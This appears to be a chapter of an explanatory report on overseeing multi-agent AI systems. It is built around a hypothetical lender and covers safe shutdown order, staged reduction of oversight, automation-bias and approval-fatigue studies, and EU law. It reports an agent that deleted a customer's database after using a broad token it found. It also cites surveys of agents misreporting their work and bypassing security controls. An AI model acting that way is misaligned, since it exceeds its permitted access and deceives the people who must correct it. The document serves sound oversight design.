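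The agent had been working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway said nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. It found a long-lived access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway the deletion request.

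The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's system accepted the request because the token was valid, but a valid token doesn't show that anyone approved the action.

The later points of intervention offered little protection. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the route the agent used deleted data immediately. Nobody could have been expected to press a stop button within nine seconds. The only remaining option was to reverse the deletion. The backups also appeared to be gone, but Railway had kept separate copies elsewhere and later restored the data.

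Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from software too. Software can still request a deletion by mistake, but people have two days to reverse it, so reviewing requests afterwards can work. The lender could get a similar benefit by holding approved payments until the next morning.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to projects that the customer selects. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. It could also bypass the tools if it found another broad token on the computer, as this agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. The lender has to give its agents narrow credentials and also keep powerful ones out of any file the agents can read.

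### Stopping several agents safely

Stopping a single agent can be as simple as ending its program. In a multi-agent system, other agents may continue the work, restart the stopped agent or act on a message it has already sent. A safe stop needs to follow an order:

1. Block outgoing actions. The software that carries tool calls refuses new payments, letters and changes to loan records.
2. Stop the coordinator and prevent any agent from starting another.
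3. Stop every agent that the coordinator or its helpers started.
4. Hold the queued messages without delivering or deleting them.
5. Find out which actions were half finished, then complete or reverse them.
6. Put the system into a safe state that the lender has defined in advance.

Blocking the tools comes before telling the agents to stop, because a "stop" message may wait behind other messages or reach an agent halfway through a long step. An agent without tools can keep running and waste computing time, but it can't send money.

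Operators have to stop the coordinator before its workers because it may treat unresponsive workers as failed and start replacements. The headache system described earlier had code that did this whenever a chosen agent failed to respond, which is useful in normal operation but not during a shutdown.

To find agents started by other agents, the software needs a register that lists each agent, the agent that started it and the run it belongs to. If the register misses an agent, that agent still loses its access when its credential expires, within 15 minutes, as long as the software refuses to renew it.

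Messages left in a queue when the system is stopped can still be acted on after it restarts. Suppose a lender halts the system because it suspects that a batch of accounts is forged, and an instruction to pay an applicant is still waiting. If the queue restarts the next day, the payment goes out even though the reason for the stop still applies. Deleting all the queued messages could also do harm, since one might be a genuine applicant's only request for a correction. A person should therefore decide which messages to release, and the software should check each one again against current approvals.

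Unfinished work is hardest to deal with when it involves another organisation. For example, the lender's software may have sent a payment but stopped before recording it, so the bank's records, rather than the agent's last message, show whether the money moved. The lender can safely try again after the restart if each payment carries a unique number and the bank refuses to process the same number twice.

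The safe state for a system depends on the work it is doing. Turning everything off may be dangerous, as it would be for a vehicle on a motorway. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) survey agents for power grids, vehicles and other engineering systems. They cite a safety standard under which designers define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them and switch it to a safe fallback. They also recommend displays that let operators distinguish normal, degraded, abnormal and unsafe behaviour.

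For the lender, the safe state could mean that no new money or decision letters go out, existing borrowers can still make payments, and officers handle open applications by hand. This requires enough officers who still know how to process applications themselves. The lender should practise the stop on a test copy of the system and check whether any agent acts after it. Some stops need to be automatic, such as a limit on payments per minute, because agents can do damage faster than a person can react.

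### A schedule for reducing oversight

The amount of oversight can change as evidence accumulates. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported the state's approval of the Nolla acne system in October 2026, with three stages of review by physicians. The published descriptions do not call it a multi-agent system, but a lender could use the same kind of schedule for one. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the details:

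| Stage | Patients | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

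To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If it misses a target, it stays at its current stage, so oversight can't loosen just because time passes or a request goes unanswered. A critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to physicians, a safe state in which patients can still get treatment.

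The schedule suits these low-risk treatments. Under the formula above, later review makes sense when a mistake does little lasting harm, and a week on the wrong acne cream is usually easy to put right. Similarly, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use when the harm from a wrong answer would be greater or harder to undo.

In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), sent before the acne pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen objected that such schedules make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This objection has some statistical weight. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be about 3%, since a rate that high would produce no events 5% of the time. With 500 patients, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. The monthly sample could also miss a small group of wrong prescriptions, though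 the review of every reported side effect should catch some of those that harm patients.

A good record on one kind of case may also be weak evidence about another. Utah changed its rules for Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, for this reason. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 before that group can advance. A lender should likewise keep separate records for, say, restaurants and building firms, so that success with one does not reduce oversight of the other.

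The lender could use such a schedule for requests for missing documents, where an officer can soon tell whether a request was right. The schedule is much less suitable for loan approvals. After 100 loans, the lender would know how often its agents agreed with its officers, but most of the eventual defaults would not yet have happened. It should keep requiring an officer's approval before payment at least until it has repayment records for those loans, and return to full review if it changes the model.

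## Whether human review works, and what the law requires

Suppose the lender's agents handle 2,000 applications a day and send 15% of them to credit officers, each with a recommendation to approve or decline. An officer spends six minutes on each of these 300 files, so review takes 30 hours of work a day. The agents' recommendation is wrong in 60 of the 2,000 cases. Referral catches 70% of those, so 42 reach an officer, and officers spot 60% of the 42. The number of errors they stop is

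60 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 25

About 35 still pass. Officers never see 18 of these and overlook the other 17.

All of these numbers are invented. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Wrong recommendations that pass | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 30 hours |
| Refer every case | 24 | 200 hours |
| Officers spot 90% of the errors they see | 22 | 30 hours |
| Officers spot 44% | 42 | 30 hours |
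| Officers spot 14% | 54 | 30 hours |

The review's effectiveness depends most on the share of errors that officers spot. Raising that share to 90% would help slightly more than having officers read every file. The lender can count referrals and hours, but it is least likely to know this share because the errors that officers overlook leave no record.

### Undue reliance on a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A credit officer could make the first error by approving a loan based on a misread cash flow, and the second by assuming a file is sound because the verifier accepted it.

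Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

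The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. If the lender's officers can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree, the form favours approval.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well people catch errors in a multi-agent system's output. Three agents scored teaching videos, and 12 people with teaching experience reviewed the scores. The researchers had planted 26 wrong scores, each off by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers knew that the system could make mistakes, but not that the researchers had planted any. They disagreed with 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

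At those rates, the lender's officers would catch about 18 of the 42 wrong recommendations they see and object to about 26 of the 258 correct ones, so most of their objections would be mistaken. The invented 60% therefore looks optimistic, especially since the experts had scored every video themselves before seeing the system's scores, an advantage the officers lack. Deciding first is known to reduce over-reliance. The experts seldom changed their scores afterwards, which protected them from the planted errors.

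Reviewers also need to know the subject. One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The agents flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

### Approval by habit

People who approve many requests in a row may stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

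That figure alone proves little, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People in this test stopped only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

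Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes could not damage their own projects. Willison accepts that constant confirmation requests do not make people behave safely, but points out that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study. In that study, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions and gave it more autonomy as they gained experience.

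Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with a few substantial questions than with many small ones. It doesn't show that they catch 39% of errors, because they may reject many plans as a matter of taste. The difference is still a reason for the lender to have officers judge a whole proposal and let code check each routine step.

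### Whether showing disagreement helps

The lender could show officers where its agents disagreed, hoping they would look harder at those files. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a similar idea on 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. An AI gave an overall verdict on each car, and some participants also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed.

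| | Overall verdict only | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing agreement made people trust the advice more, whether it was right or wrong, while showing disagreement had almost no effect. Overall accuracy still rose because the advice was usually right, but the same effect could lose a lender money. Suppose the agents recommend 100 loans and 75 of them are good. If loan officers' decisions shifted by the same amount, they would approve about 6.9 more good loans, gaining $41,000 at the earlier figure of $6,000 each, and 3.1 more bad ones, losing about $137,000 at $44,000 each.

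Agreement between AIs is more informative in some systems than in this experiment. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions changed their answers more readily, and did better, when two AIs agreed. But *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that disagreement within a panel of AI advisers made people rely less on the majority without necessarily making their decisions more accurate.

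The reasons agents disagree may be more useful to a reviewer than the fact that they disagree. In *CHORAL*, Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps psychiatrists prepare for follow-up visits. Separate agents assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep from data such as a patient's activity and phone use. Each agent makes its assessment before seeing the others. A coordinator combines the assessments, and the agents can then object, citing evidence. The clinician can read the objections and any changes that followed.

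Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians each read two case reports from this system and two from a single agent, and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Support for | Single agent | CHORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Finding alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 |
| Finding grounds to challenge the system | 4.45 | 5.07 |
| Telling what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 |
| Deciding which concerns come first | 4.95 | 5.02 |
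| Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but they reflect opinions, and the study did not measure whether clinicians caught more errors. In a separate test on students' data, only 29% of CHORAL's warnings that a patient would get worse proved right, so there were errors to catch. The two versions also differed in their displays and their access to evidence, so the ratings cannot show what the extra agents contributed.

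The interviews suggest how disagreement among agents can help. One clinician went back to the patient's data to see which interpretation it supported. Another said they probably would not read every exchange but felt more comfortable knowing that several agents had checked the answer. That comfort is largely unjustified, because all the agents run on the same model. The lender should therefore show an officer the disputed figure and the page it came from, and should not present agreement among its agents as independent confirmation.

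### Failures that users expect to miss

Officers can only correct what they notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not want. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly from forums about coding and language models, and used a language model to identify 6,623 reports of such failures. They sorted these into 23 types, of which the most common were continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an instruction (13.0%) and departing from the agreed plan (11.5%). In another 10.3%, the agent misreported what it had done.

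The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate five types of failure each. Users tended to expect the failures they considered more severe to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control had the highest severity rating, 4.24 out of 5. Only one of the 14 people asked about leaks of private information had experienced one, which could mean that leaks are rare or that users seldom find out.

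These are expectations about written scenarios, so they don't measure what people would really miss. The survey does show that unprompted memory is unreliable. Participants recalled only 14 of the 23 types before seeing any scenarios, but for every type, at least one person reported having experienced it after reading a description. The lender would therefore learn little by asking officers which errors they remember.

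Experienced users most often respond to a failure by changing the agent's instructions or checking more of its work. One user learned to inspect the changes to a file instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues point out that a raw trace does not solve the problem, because the user has to work out what each step was for. They recommend organising the record around the user's goals and attaching evidence from the system, such as screenshots. For the credit officer, this would mean seeing "cash flow for 2025" next to the relevant part of page 7.

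### Oversight or a place to put the blame

Supporters of human review argue that it works when reviewers have good evidence, enough time and the authority to disagree. One example of good evidence is the saved record of the clinical agent described earlier, which Bao and colleagues used to trace the agent's confident errors. When they left out two blood tests and repeated the diagnosis, accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. But they already knew the correct diagnosis, whereas a reviewer has to suspect an error before looking for its cause.

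Critics reply that organisations often keep a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and a human operator may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An officer who has six minutes per file, cannot open the accounts and has to explain every refusal to a sales manager is in that position.

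The experiments strongly support the critics' case against rapid approvals. They also give the supporters some hope for slower review, but the experts in the teaching study still missed more than half of the planted errors. The lender should not count an officer's signature as a safeguard until it has measured how well officers catch errors.

### How to measure a review

The most direct way to measure how often officers catch errors is to plant some. The lender can take old files with known answers, insert a wrong figure or recommendation, and mix them in with the day's referrals. The software must prevent any planted file from leading to a real letter or payment. If officers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. If they catch 12 of 20, the range is roughly 40% to 80%. The planted errors should include small ones, because large ones are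 easier to spot.

An override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject, is useful only alongside such a test. If officers caught 60% of wrong recommendations and rejected 10% of correct ones, they would reject 51 of the 300 referred recommendations, or 17%. Rejecting 17% at random would produce the same override rate but stop only seven errors instead of 25. The lender should therefore measure separately how often officers reject wrong and correct recommendations, and check whether either rate changes during a long shift.

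Officers can also judge a sample of files before they see the agents' proposal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes how to use this method to measure automation bias, by recording how often a person abandons a correct first judgement for wrong advice.

None of this finds the 18 errors that the agents never refer. To find any of those, officers have to read a random sample of the other 1,700 files. Reading 50 files would take five hours a day. Over 20 working days, the sample would contain about 11 errors, of which the officers might spot six.

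### What the EU's AI Act requires

If the lender assessed applicants in the European Union, two laws would be especially relevant. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. The Act therefore probably covers a loan to a sole trader but not one to a limited company.

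Article 14 requires the designers of a high-risk system to make effective human oversight possible. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every loan. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since Dong and colleagues had told their experts to "verify, don't copy".

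Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and users generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, although banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law. The lender needs to keep its traces for longer than six months, until it knows whether loans are repaid.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

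### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

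Article 22 may apply even if a lender's officer makes the final decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, December 2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that a person would meet their payment obligations and sold that score to lenders. The agency argued that the lenders made the decisions, but the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the agency would not be responsible for the decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

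Under the SCHUFA judgment, a data-processing agent's score could legally be the decision, even if its designers describe the agent as only preparing information. An example is a supplier's agent that gives a sole trader a 30% chance of default, when the lender's officers decline almost everyone with a score like that. The extractor's $180,000 is further from the SCHUFA case because it records a fact and doesn't predict anything about a person. The coverage ratio is between the two because it is simple arithmetic, but the lender's code removes "approve" whenever the ratio is below 1.25.

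The Court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". If officers follow a score 97% of the time, the score may be good or the officers may be approving out of habit. The lender would have better evidence of real human involvement if its records showed that officers opened other documents, had the power to depart from the score and sometimes did so for stated reasons.

The AI Act treats preparatory work similarly. A separate system that only performs a preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk rules, but not if it profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict whether they will repay a loan.

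### Who answers when several suppliers contribute

Suppose one company supplies the extractor, another supplies the default score and the lender builds the rest. The lender chose the agents, connected them and made the loan decision, so it is the natural party for an applicant to hold responsible. Under the AI Act, it is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. If it puts the combined credit system into service under its own name, it probably also becomes the "provider", which has duties covering design, documentation and logging.

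Suppliers keep some duties. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Many free and open-source components are exempt. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the company that supplies the score may be directly responsible for it. When several organisations are responsible for damage caused by the same unlawful processing, the GDPR lets the person harmed claim full compensation from any of them. The organisation that pays can then recover the others' shares.

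The framework for agents from Singapore's IMDA is voluntary guidance and leaves existing legal duties in place. It recommends that organisations make people meaningfully accountable and allocate responsibilities among the parties that build, supply and use an agent.

A division of responsibility is hard to enforce if nobody can show which agent failed. The lender's contract with each supplier should therefore cover access to traces, notice of model updates, and who pays for which kind of error. The lender should also let its officers reject a supplier's output, because an officer who has to accept the score cannot fairly be held responsible for the loan.
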